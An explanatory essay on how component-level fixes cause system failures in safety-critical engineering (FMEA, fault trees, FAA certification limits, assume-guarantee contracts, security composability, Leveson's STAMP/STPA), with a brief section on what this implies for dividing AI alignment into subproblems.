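# Component fixes that cause system failures in safety-critical engineering, and what they show about AI alignment

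## Parts, repairs and hazards

Safety-critical engineering is the design and upkeep of systems that can kill people or destroy something very costly when they go wrong, such as aircraft, reactors, railway signals and chemical plants. Most of the daily work is on individual parts. An engineer finds a defect in a valve or a piece of code, repairs it and tests the repair. This usually improves the system but sometimes makes it worse, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after Boeing added software to correct one trait of the model's handling.

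Engineers disagree about whether such cases are lapses that more careful work on each part would prevent, or evidence that nobody can make a system safe by working on its parts alone. When American engineers developed the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, no one was specifically assigned to the safety of the whole system. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). System safety then developed as a separate discipline in the defence and space industries, where new designs kept going beyond what engineers knew.

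### Components and interfaces

A component is a part of a system that someone can specify, build or change on its own. The definition is loose because the same system can be divided in many ways. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, gives the example of an aircraft, which one engineer might divide by function (propulsion, navigation, braking) and another by physical piece (engines, wings, fuselage). Anyone who uses both lists has to assume that they match up in direct and known ways. Braking makes that assumption hard to defend, because it involves the wheels, the engines and a good deal of software.

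An interface is everything through which one component can affect another, whether or not anyone wrote it down. People often use the word more narrowly, for things such as the plugs and wires between two devices or the data one program passes to another. The computer scientist David Parnas thought this narrow meaning dangerous. In *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, he wrote that the connections between modules are "the assumptions which the modules make about each other". An engineer may therefore change one module alone only if everything the other modules assume about it stays true.

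The rule is hard to obey because many assumptions appear in no document. A program may work only because another program has always answered within a tenth of a second. If someone replaces the fast program with a slower and more accurate one, the system can break even though the wires and data formats stay the same. Assumptions can also become false over time. According to *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of a book by Leveson, accidents often happen when a change to a system or its surroundings violates the assumptions of the original hazard analysis, so that a safe design becomes unsafe.

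### Hazard, reliability and safety

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system cannot accept, such as a death, a poisoned river or a wrecked spacecraft. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, takes those conditions to be a particular set of worst-case conditions in the system's environment, so a system can be in a hazardous state many times before a loss occurs.

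*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) describes two ferry voyages that show the difference between a hazard and a loss. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took water onto a car deck with no dividing walls, and capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, one of its sister ships had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived safely. The hazard was the same on both voyages, but only the *Herald* met the conditions that turned it into a loss. The accident report pointed to the ship's speed and the shallow water among those conditions.

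Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification says, over a given time and under given conditions. A failure is a departure from the specification, so judging whether something failed requires knowing what it was supposed to do. Leveson notes that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop the car in that distance. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. This definition does not depend on a specification, so a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

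Suppose a footpath crosses a factory's private railway line, with a motorised gate between the path and the track. A walker presses a button, the gate opens, and a controller closes it thirty seconds later. The specification requires nothing else of the controller, which has never failed to do this in ten years. The controller is perfectly reliable but unsafe, because it has also closed the gate on anyone standing in the gap. The button fails to register about one press in three, well short of its specification, but it is safe because a failed press only leaves the gate shut and the walker annoyed. An engineer who ranked the two parts by failure rate would replace the button first.

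### Three ways a repair goes wrong

One day the gate bruises a walker, and the factory decides to do something about it.

The repair may leave the hazard in place. The managers conclude that the walker dawdled, so they put up a notice telling people to cross quickly. Fewer people may linger, but the gate still cannot stop for anyone who does.

The cargo door of the DC-10 airliner is a real case of this. In June 1972 a door opened in flight near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it, and the pilot was able to land only because he had taught himself to fly the aircraft on its engines alone. Federal investigators and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and chose a fix to stop handlers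 from forcing the door shut. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed, the control cables broke, and 346 people died. The American regulator waited until after this crash to order modifications that removed the hazard. In Leveson's reading, the company had tried to eliminate one event in the chain and left the design flaws in place.

A repair may also add a new fault. Suppose the factory fits the gate with a sensor to stop it when someone is in the way, but the sensor's bracket is weak, and the sensor falls into the track and jams the gate open. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a similar failure in 1966 at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked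 the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

A repair may also work exactly as specified but conflict with another part. With a sound bracket, the sensor now holds the gate open for as long as anyone is in the gap, as the factory wanted. But a signal further up the line, which nobody thought to check, turns green for trains forty seconds after the gate opens. This used to be safe because the gate had always closed by then. At the end of a shift, a stream of workers keeps the gate open for a minute, and a train sets off towards them. This is an interaction failure, because the sensor, the controller and the signal all met their specifications but caused harm in combination.

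Real interaction failures tend to look just as odd. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries move with their engines off, so the device worked as designed and disabled the rental cars on board. The ferry system stopped until tow trucks had removed them. Nobody was hurt. The handbook also describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so a safeguard blocks them until switches detect weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers blocked, the aircraft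 accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

Different checks find these problems. A bench test of the new sensor could reveal the weak bracket, but no bench test would reveal the trouble with the signal, because the sensor and the signal would each pass. The notice about crossing briskly has no fault of its own, so someone has to go back to the hazard and check whether the system can still reach it.

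### What it would mean for hazards to decompose

If hazards could always be handled one part at a time, these troubles would be matters of skill. The idea needs an exact statement. Take a system with hazards H₁ to Hₘ. The hazards decompose if engineers can find changes d₁ to dₘ that meet two conditions:

1. Each change dᵢ touches one component, and the system with that change alone can no longer reach Hᵢ.
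2. The system with all the changes together can reach none of the hazards H₁ to Hₘ, and no new hazard that the changes brought with them.

Engineers who work part by part routinely check the first condition, but the argument is about the second. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, calls a closely related requirement composability. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, he asks that a property engineers have established for one component should still hold when they put the system together, even if other parts of the system have faults.

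The crossing has two hazards. The gate can close on a person, and a train can move while the gate is open. If the signal originally had no timer, adding the forty-second timer removes the train hazard, provided that the controller stays the same. The sensor removes the gate hazard. Each change passes the first condition, but together they bring the train hazard back. If the engineers instead replace the timer by giving the signal its own switch on the gatepost, so that it turns green only when the gate is shut, both hazards stay removed however long the workers take. The same hazards decompose under one choice of changes but not another, so a single bad combination does not settle whether hazards decompose. Engineers may have to know about both parts before they can find changes that work together.

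Safety requirements can themselves conflict. Leveson gives the example of an automated train whose doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere if passengers need to escape. No door controller can always obey both rules as written. Someone has to decide what counts as an emergency and what the rest of the train should do during one, so the conflict can't be resolved in the door controller alone.

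There is also a formal case in which the second condition fails. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models AI agents as sets of capabilities, with rules that say which capabilities together produce a further one. Write cl(A) for everything that an agent with the set A can reach by applying the rules. Let u₁ be the ability to read customer records, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the company, and f a leak of the records, with one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

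- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The two agents are each safe alone but unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. The proof shows that checking agents one at a time cannot guarantee the safety of the group, but not how often real systems contain such unsafe combinations. Of 900 records of software tasks that use several tools, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities at once, but that figure includes harmless steps, such as booking a flight, which needs both a price and a visa check.

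### Why the question arises for AI

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers often split it into alignment subproblems to be solved separately, because the whole is too hard to tackle at once and several teams can work in parallel. Engineers split up an aircraft for the same reasons. In one familiar split, developers first write an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment) and then get the trained model to pursue that objective rather than another (inner alignment). In an essay summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), the researcher Alex Turner objected that this turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. A different kind of division has since become common. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe a field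 that used to look for a single solution and now increasingly combines several imperfect techniques, in the hope that one will work where another fails. They ask whether the techniques would fail in the same conditions. With either kind of division, someone has to know whether a solution that works alone still works alongside the others, a question engineers have argued about for much longer than AI researchers have.

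The engineering argument has produced three views. The first is that hazards can be fixed part by part, as long as engineers state what each part assumes about the rest and check those assumptions. The second, which Leveson defends, is that safety is a property of the whole system and engineers have to control it at that level. The third, held by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that some accidents are inevitable in certain kinds of systems, and that added safeguards can themselves cause accidents.

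## The view that hazards can be solved part by part

No single engineer can understand a whole airliner, so its builders have to divide the work. Defenders of solving hazards part by part accept that the parts interact. They argue that the interactions happen through interfaces, that engineers can write down and check what crosses an interface, and that when a repair makes a system worse, somebody skipped a check. At the railway crossing, the factory let the gate stay open longer without asking who relied on the old timing. On this view, engineers should routinely ask who relies on a part's current behavior before they change it.

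### Working up from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the components. According to Lindsey's (2024) *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, its goal is to find out how any single failure can affect the system. The analysts first decide how finely to divide the system, for example into whole boxes or individual circuits. For each item, they list the ways it can fail, called failure modes, and the likely causes. They then trace the effect of each failure mode on the item itself, the next larger assembly and the whole system. They also note how the failure would be detected and what would limit the harm, and they rate its severity and likelihood. If one failure would stop the system from doing its job and nothing compensates for it, they mark it as a single point failure.

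Suppose an aircraft cannot land without its elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. Two channels can move the elevator, each with its own computer and motor, and either is enough. One row of the FMEA covers channel A's motor stopping. Channel B still moves the elevator, so the aircraft has lost only its spare. The next row covers the same motor jamming. The jammed motor holds the elevator still, channel B cannot move it, and the aircraft crashes. The design looked redundant but had a single point failure, which the analysts found by examining one part at a time. The engineers might add a clutch that disconnects a jammed motor, and the FMEA would then need rows for the clutch's own failures.

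FMEA considers one failure at a time, and only the failures that someone thought to list. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft makers, warns that analysts typically identify only the dominant failure modes. They can miss, for example, an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch it. Modern microcircuits also have too many pieces for anyone to analyse them all.

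### Working back from the accident

Fault tree analysis runs in the other direction. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used it in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. It has four main steps:

1. Define the system, its boundaries and the bad outcome to explain, which engineers call the top event.
2. Ask what could directly cause the top event, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on down. Join the causes with gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if any one of them does.
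3. Find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that bring about the top event.
4. Study those sets and, if failure rates are available, calculate the probability of the top event. A set with only one member is a single point failure.

In the aircraft with the clutches fitted, the top event is that the elevator stops responding. Under it sits an AND gate with two inputs, the failure of channel A and the failure of channel B. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the two fail independently. Then

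P(top event) = P(A) × P(B) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or 1 in 100 million per hour.

Suppose both channels share one power supply, which has a 1 in a million chance of failing in an hour. The tree gains an OR gate at the top and a second cut set, containing only the supply. The total rises to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times higher, and nearly all of the risk comes from the supply, even though it is the most reliable part in the system. If each channel gets its own supply, the total falls back to about 1.02 × 10⁻⁸. An engineer can see from the tree which part to change and how much the change will help.

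The calculation also assumes that both channels are working when the hour begins. Suppose channel B is a spare whose failure nobody would notice between checks, and mechanics check it every 1,000 flight hours. The chance that it has already failed rises to almost 10 per cent by the next check and averages about 5 per cent. The risk of losing both channels is then about 5 in a million per hour, roughly 500 times the figure from the simple tree. If a manufacturer cannot eliminate a hidden failure, the FAA accepts a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can go unnoticed. To meet that limit, mechanics would have to check channel B at least every ten hours.

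Nobody could confirm such small probabilities by testing the finished system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait to see one failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. If channels fail independently, engineers can instead test each one for a feasible time and multiply the failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli thought independence was a reasonable assumption for physical faults in hardware with separate housings, power supplies and shielding, though nobody can prove it. They rejected the assumption for design flaws, including software flaws, because these can make several channels fail for the same reason (a common-cause failure).

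According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more of them. NASA instead relied on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

### How aircraft certification divides the risk

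Aircraft certification applies these methods under fixed limits. Manufacturers identify failure conditions, meaning the effects that failures or errors can have on the aircraft and the people in it, and grade each one by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. The FAA uses five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
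| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

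The two-channel elevator's failure probability is 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit for catastrophic failures. A third independent channel would in theory reduce the probability to 1 in a trillion.

The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check this proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

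10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

This turns a limit on the whole aircraft into limits that teams can meet separately. The arithmetic is sound even if the conditions are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The weak point is the list of conditions. If there are 300 catastrophic conditions, or if the analysts missed one, every team can meet its limit while the aircraft exceeds its own.

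Certification also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition. The shared power supply would therefore be unacceptable even if its maker reduced the failure rate to one in a trillion. Manufacturers must also show that failures are independent before multiplying their probabilities; otherwise, the FAA counts them as a single failure. The single-failure rule has a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree simply would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it.

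Under the same guidance, a manufacturer can often assess one system at a time if the interfaces between systems are few and simple. If the systems are complex or closely integrated, the FAA wants the analysis to start from the whole aircraft and work down. One of its advisory groups had warned in 1998 that methods designed for simple systems might not cover highly integrated ones, particularly those that depend on software. Exhaustive testing of such systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all their possible states. Manufacturers may instead use a disciplined process to check for errors in the design, the implementation and the requirements, including the requirements that manage interactions between systems.

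### Contracts

Computer scientists have a more exact way to handle interfaces. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. It puts on paper the assumptions that Parnas said modules make about each other. Take the gate and the signal at the crossing before anyone fitted the sensor:

- The gate assumes that it has power (A₁). It guarantees to be shut within 35 seconds of opening (G₁).
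- The signal assumes that the gate is shut within 40 seconds of opening (A₂). It guarantees to turn green only when the gate is shut (G₂).

Under the assume-guarantee rule, if the surroundings satisfy A₁ and G₁ implies A₂, the two components together deliver both G₁ and G₂. A gate that shuts within 35 seconds also shuts within 40, so the crossing is safe from this hazard. The engineers have shown this without studying the inside of either component.

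With the sensor fitted, the gate can guarantee only that it will shut within 35 seconds of the last person leaving the gap. This guarantee does not imply A₂, and an engineer comparing the two contracts would find the problem before it affected a train. The rule also lets engineers safely replace a component without consulting anyone, as long as the new one assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. The gate with the sensor guarantees less, so it fails this test.

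Components often depend on each other in a circle. Suppose a pump keeps the pressure in a pipe below 5 bar provided that a valve is at least half open, and the valve's controller keeps it at least half open provided that the pressure is below 5 bar. Without any reference to time, these contracts permit a disaster in which the pressure is high and the valve is shut, because each guarantee applies only while the other holds. The repair is to have each component guarantee that it will stay within its limit at the next moment if the other has stayed within its limit up to now. If both start within their limits, neither can be the first to leave them, so both stay within them.

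Contracts cover only what people write down. A contract could have exposed the problem with rental cars on the Washington ferries, but only if somebody had thought to list the assumption that a car never moves with its engine off. Defenders of contracts see such cases as a reason to write better ones. Proving that every component meets its contract also doesn't protect against a hazard that none of the contracts cover.

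### Aviation's record

The strongest practical evidence for this way of working is that airliners rarely crash. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. The fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. If flights average two hours, the recent rate is about one fatal accident in 11 million flight hours from all causes, which is close to what the British regulator allowed Concorde for system faults alone. The FAA has kept the Concorde probability limits because it judges that the safety achieved in service is still acceptable.

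The airline safety record is good evidence that engineers can make a very complicated machine very safe while dividing up most of the work, but weaker evidence that dividing up the work made it safe. The most common accidents in IATA's count for 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Pilot training, runway design and air traffic control all affect how many of these accidents happen. Certification also isn't done purely part by part, since regulators require manufacturers to consider systems in relation to one another as well as separately.

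### Properties that do not survive joining

Contracts work because joining a component to others takes away some of its possible behaviours and adds none. Its neighbours send it only certain inputs, so it does only some of the things it could do on its own. A guarantee that something never happens therefore still holds after the components are joined. For example, if a pump never exceeds 5 bar whatever its inputs, it will not exceed 5 bar with a valve attached.

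Other properties, such as secrecy, depend on what else could have happened. Noninterference, a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, applies to a computer that handles both secret and public information. It requires that the public outputs stay the same when all the secret inputs are deleted. This suits a machine whose outputs follow strictly from its inputs. A version called deducibility security covers machines that can respond to the same inputs in more than one way. It requires that whatever a public user sees be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so that the user can never rule any of them out. Secrecy then depends on there being other explanations for what the user sees, and joining two machines can remove those explanations.

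The computer scientist Daryl McCullough studied this problem in the late 1980s, notably in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives an example with two machines.

Machine 1 receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times. It publicly outputs "stop" and then whether the total number of secret messages it had received and sent before the stop was odd or even. When the machine runs on its own, a public user who reads "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because the machine may have sent either an odd or an even number of messages. Machine 2 works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

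The two machines are then connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other and Machine 1's stop signal goes to Machine 2. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If three messages pass, both machines report "odd". But if a secret message also reaches Machine 1 from outside, Machine 1 counts four and reports "even" while Machine 2 still reports "odd". A public user who sees the reports disagree knows that a secret input arrived, so the combined system leaks information even though each machine meets its specification.

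The leak in this example is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. The result refutes the general claim that a system has a property whenever all its parts have it. It does not apply to most of the hazards that aircraft certifiers deal with, which are events that must not happen.

McCullough's answer was to ask more of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stronger property called restrictiveness, which survives joining. Call two states of a machine equivalent if they differ only in secret information. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

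1. It can accept any input in any state.
2. If it starts from either of two equivalent states and receives inputs that differ only in their secret part, it can end in equivalent states.
3. Whatever outputs it can produce from one state, it can match from any equivalent state, apart from secret ones, and again end in equivalent states.

Machine 2 breaks the second condition, because a secret message just before the stop signal changes what it will report. The proof that restrictiveness survives joining compares two runs of the joined system that start in equivalent states. When one machine acts, its outputs in the two runs differ only in secrets. The other machine receives those outputs as inputs, so by the second condition it can end in equivalent states too. Restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property for the kind of machine that Goguen and Meseguer had in mind, so the problem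 arises only with machines that have some freedom in how they respond.

The stronger definition rejects Machine 2, even though that machine leaks nothing on its own. The first condition excludes any machine that sometimes refuses an input, though Brackin and colleagues say such a machine may be secure. They also found restrictiveness awkward for components that share resources, and wrote a separate version for those components. An even stricter property, separability, requires a system to behave like two independent systems, one secret and one public. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes separable systems as certainly secure, but calls it unrealistic to expect separability in practice.

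Engineers can instead keep the weaker definition and restrict how they connect the parts. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that joining components preserves noninterference if there is no feedback, meaning that no signal path leads from one component through another and back to the first. The two machines in the example do have feedback, since each sends messages to the other. Banning feedback would rule out most control systems, such as an autopilot that moves the elevator, measures how the nose responds and then moves the elevator again. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a method for joining components that preserves noninterference when there is feedback, but engineers who use it must consider the connections as well as the parts.

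## The view that safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that engineers who start from a system's individual parts will miss a growing share of accidents. By about 2000, according to her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she had become discouraged because engineers were diligently doing safety analyses that did not seem to have much effect on accidents. She concluded that the assumptions behind their methods no longer suited the systems people were building.

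### A reactor in which nothing failed

One of her main examples is an accident at a chemical plant in England, which the chemical safety specialist Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor, where the catalyst started a reaction that released heat. The computer also controlled the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

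One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) points out that every component, including the software, had done what its specification required. The accident was an interaction failure, which Leveson calls a system accident, using the sociologist Charles Perrow's term. She puts the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in the same class. More reliable parts would not have helped. A better oil sensor would have reported the low oil just as promptly, and the computer would have frozen the controls at the same bad moment.

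An FMEA of the plant would probably have had a reassuring entry for low gearbox oil, since a sensor detects the fault, an alarm sounds and the plant holds steady. Holding steady is usually sensible, but it was dangerous here because of what the computer was doing to two other parts of the plant.

### Why she separates safety from reliability

Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but Leveson argues that they cannot measure its safety there, because a statement about "the safety of the valve" is meaningless unless it specifies what the valve is attached to. She calls safety an emergent property that exists only when components work together in a particular environment.

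The distinction also applies to people. An operator who departs from the written procedure is unreliable by the engineering definition, but the departure sometimes prevents an accident because the procedure is wrong for the circumstances. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, one of the operators' major mistakes was to follow the procedures the utility had given them.

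Leveson therefore separates a system's requirements, which come from its purpose, from the constraints on how it may achieve that purpose. A chemical plant's purpose is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison people living nearby.

### What analysis by parts assumes

To find the weight of a complicated object, someone can take it apart, weigh the pieces and add up the results. This works because a piece weighs the same on the scales as it does in the object. Leveson and Thomas list four things that have to be true before engineers can treat other properties in this way:

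1. Each component operates independently.
2. Each component acts the same when examined alone as when it plays its part in the whole.
3. There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
4. Engineers can examine the interactions two at a time and then combine the results.

A flight simulator at the University of Graz shows how the second assumption can fail. Its rudder pedals are the same production parts as those in the certified aircraft, but they often break in the simulator and not in the aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly, as a car's does. The simulator's software left out this dip, so pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to correct the software, but someone looking only at the pedals might have ordered stronger ones or blamed the pilots.

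The English reactor breaks the fourth assumption. The accident needed catalyst in the reactor, a low flow of water and a fault signal. Any two of these were harmless without the third:

- With catalyst and low water but no fault, the computer goes on to increase the water.
- With catalyst and a fault but plenty of water, the frozen controls keep the reactor cool.
- With low water and a fault but no catalyst, there is no reaction to cool.

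An engineer who checked every pair would have found nothing wrong.

Leveson accepts that the four assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical machines, and that they still hold for some properties of newer ones. Systems theorists, whose work she draws on, distinguish these simple machines from systems such as gases, which have so many similar parts that averages describe them well. Software-heavy systems fall between the two, because their parts interact too much to be analyzed separately and are too structured to be described by averages. Physical materials used to limit how complicated a design could become, but software has removed much of that limit.

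However, her list describes the simplest kind of analysis by parts. The pump and valve formed a feedback loop and their contracts still worked, so feedback alone does not rule out a part-by-part argument.

### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative is the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as the result of inadequate control over a system, whereas a fault tree represents an accident as the result of a combination of failures. STAMP's main concepts are safety constraints, control structures and process models.

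A safety constraint is a limit on the behaviour of the whole system, which engineers turn into narrower constraints on its parts as they design it. For the reactor, the temperature must stay below a certain level. Once engineers decide to control the temperature with a condenser, water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If they then decide to have software work the valves, the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

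Engineers can leave out something important when they derive narrower constraints from a system-level one. In the accident, some water was flowing, but not enough, so the computer could have obeyed both of the narrower constraints, as Leveson words them, while the reactor overheated. To be useful, those constraints must specify how much water is needed, and engineers can work that out only by going back to the temperature limit.

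A control structure shows who or what controls what. At the plant, an operator supervises the computer and the computer works the valves. Managers are above the operator, and regulators and legislators are above the company. Each level sets limits for the one below and needs feedback to find out whether that level is keeping to them. The delay in the feedback also matters. In a public water supply, measuring leftover chlorine quickly signals possible contamination, while analysing samples gives a more accurate answer later. A good control structure uses both.

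Any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of it, called the process model. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller's has to cover many aircraft and where they are going. Interaction failures often happen because the process model no longer matches reality. For example, the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with the bow doors open, thinking they were shut.

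The forty-second timer at the factory's railway crossing was a crude process model with no feedback, which the switch on the gatepost supplied.

Investigators who trace a chain of events usually stop at the machinery or the operator, and Leveson wants them to continue up the control structure. Leveson does this in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) for a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded even though the protective equipment had worked as designed.

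Further up the system, Leveson finds that the automatic controls gave the operators little help during a restart, because engineers had configured them for normal running. The operators had no training in restarting the plant and had written their own instructions for it. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed. Other Shell plants had already had similar incidents. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

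The change of catalyst is an example of what the researcher Jacques Leplat called asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. Something similar happened with heart pacemakers, whose designers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to give pacemakers to children, the hazard analysis no longer applied.

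Leplat also found that incidents were concentrated where different groups' responsibilities met. In his study of the steel industry, 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where more than one group was at work, though these areas accounted for only a small share of all activity. At one plant, a signal that showed transport workers the blast furnace's state was left broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it.

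### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same ideas before an accident happens. Thomas uses the English reactor as a worked example in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*.

The analysts first define which losses they want to prevent, which hazards could lead to those losses and where the system ends. Thomas lists a release of the plant's toxic chemical as a hazard that could lead to deaths from exposure, and an inability to produce the plant's product as one that could lead to economic loss.

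The second step is to draw the control structure. The operator can start or stop the process, and the computer can open or close the water and catalyst valves. Information about the state of the plant passes back up the structure.

In the third step the analysts take each command in turn and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it when safety requires it.
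- The controller gives it when it creates a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

The last of these applies only to actions that take time, such as gradually opening a valve. Thomas's results for the reactor fill ten of the sixteen possible places. Each entry below gives the circumstances in which the action is unsafe:

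| Computer's command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | Catalyst valve is open | – | Too long after catalyst valve opens | Stopped too soon while catalyst valve is open |
| Close water valve | – | Catalyst valve is open | Before catalyst valve closes | – |
| Open catalyst valve | – | Water valve is not open | Too long before water valve opens | – |
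| Close catalyst valve | Water valve is closed | – | Too long after water valve closes | Stopped too soon while water valve is closed |

The end of the first row describes the accident, in which the computer began to increase the water but stopped too soon, with catalyst already in the reactor. Thomas knew about the accident when he wrote the exercise, so the exercise demonstrates the method but does not test it. It does show that an analyst can identify the dangerous action without thinking of gearboxes or oil.

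Reversing each entry gives a rule for the software. Once the catalyst valve is open, for example, the computer must keep opening the water valve until the cooling is sufficient. An engineer who compared that rule with the instruction to freeze everything after a fault would see that the computer could not always obey both. Leveson's remedy is to have the software open the water valve before the catalyst valve. If the water has reached full flow before any catalyst enters, freezing the controls leaves the cooling on. She also suggests a mechanical interlock that would prevent the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve was shut.

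The fourth step is to work out what could cause each unsafe action, and how a correct command could still fail to take effect. The instruction to freeze is one such scenario. In another, the software commands the water valve to open, but the valve sticks or something restricts the pipe. If the software treats the command as proof that water is flowing, it will release the catalyst into an uncooled reactor. The plant therefore needs a flow sensor, and the software must check its reading before releasing the catalyst.

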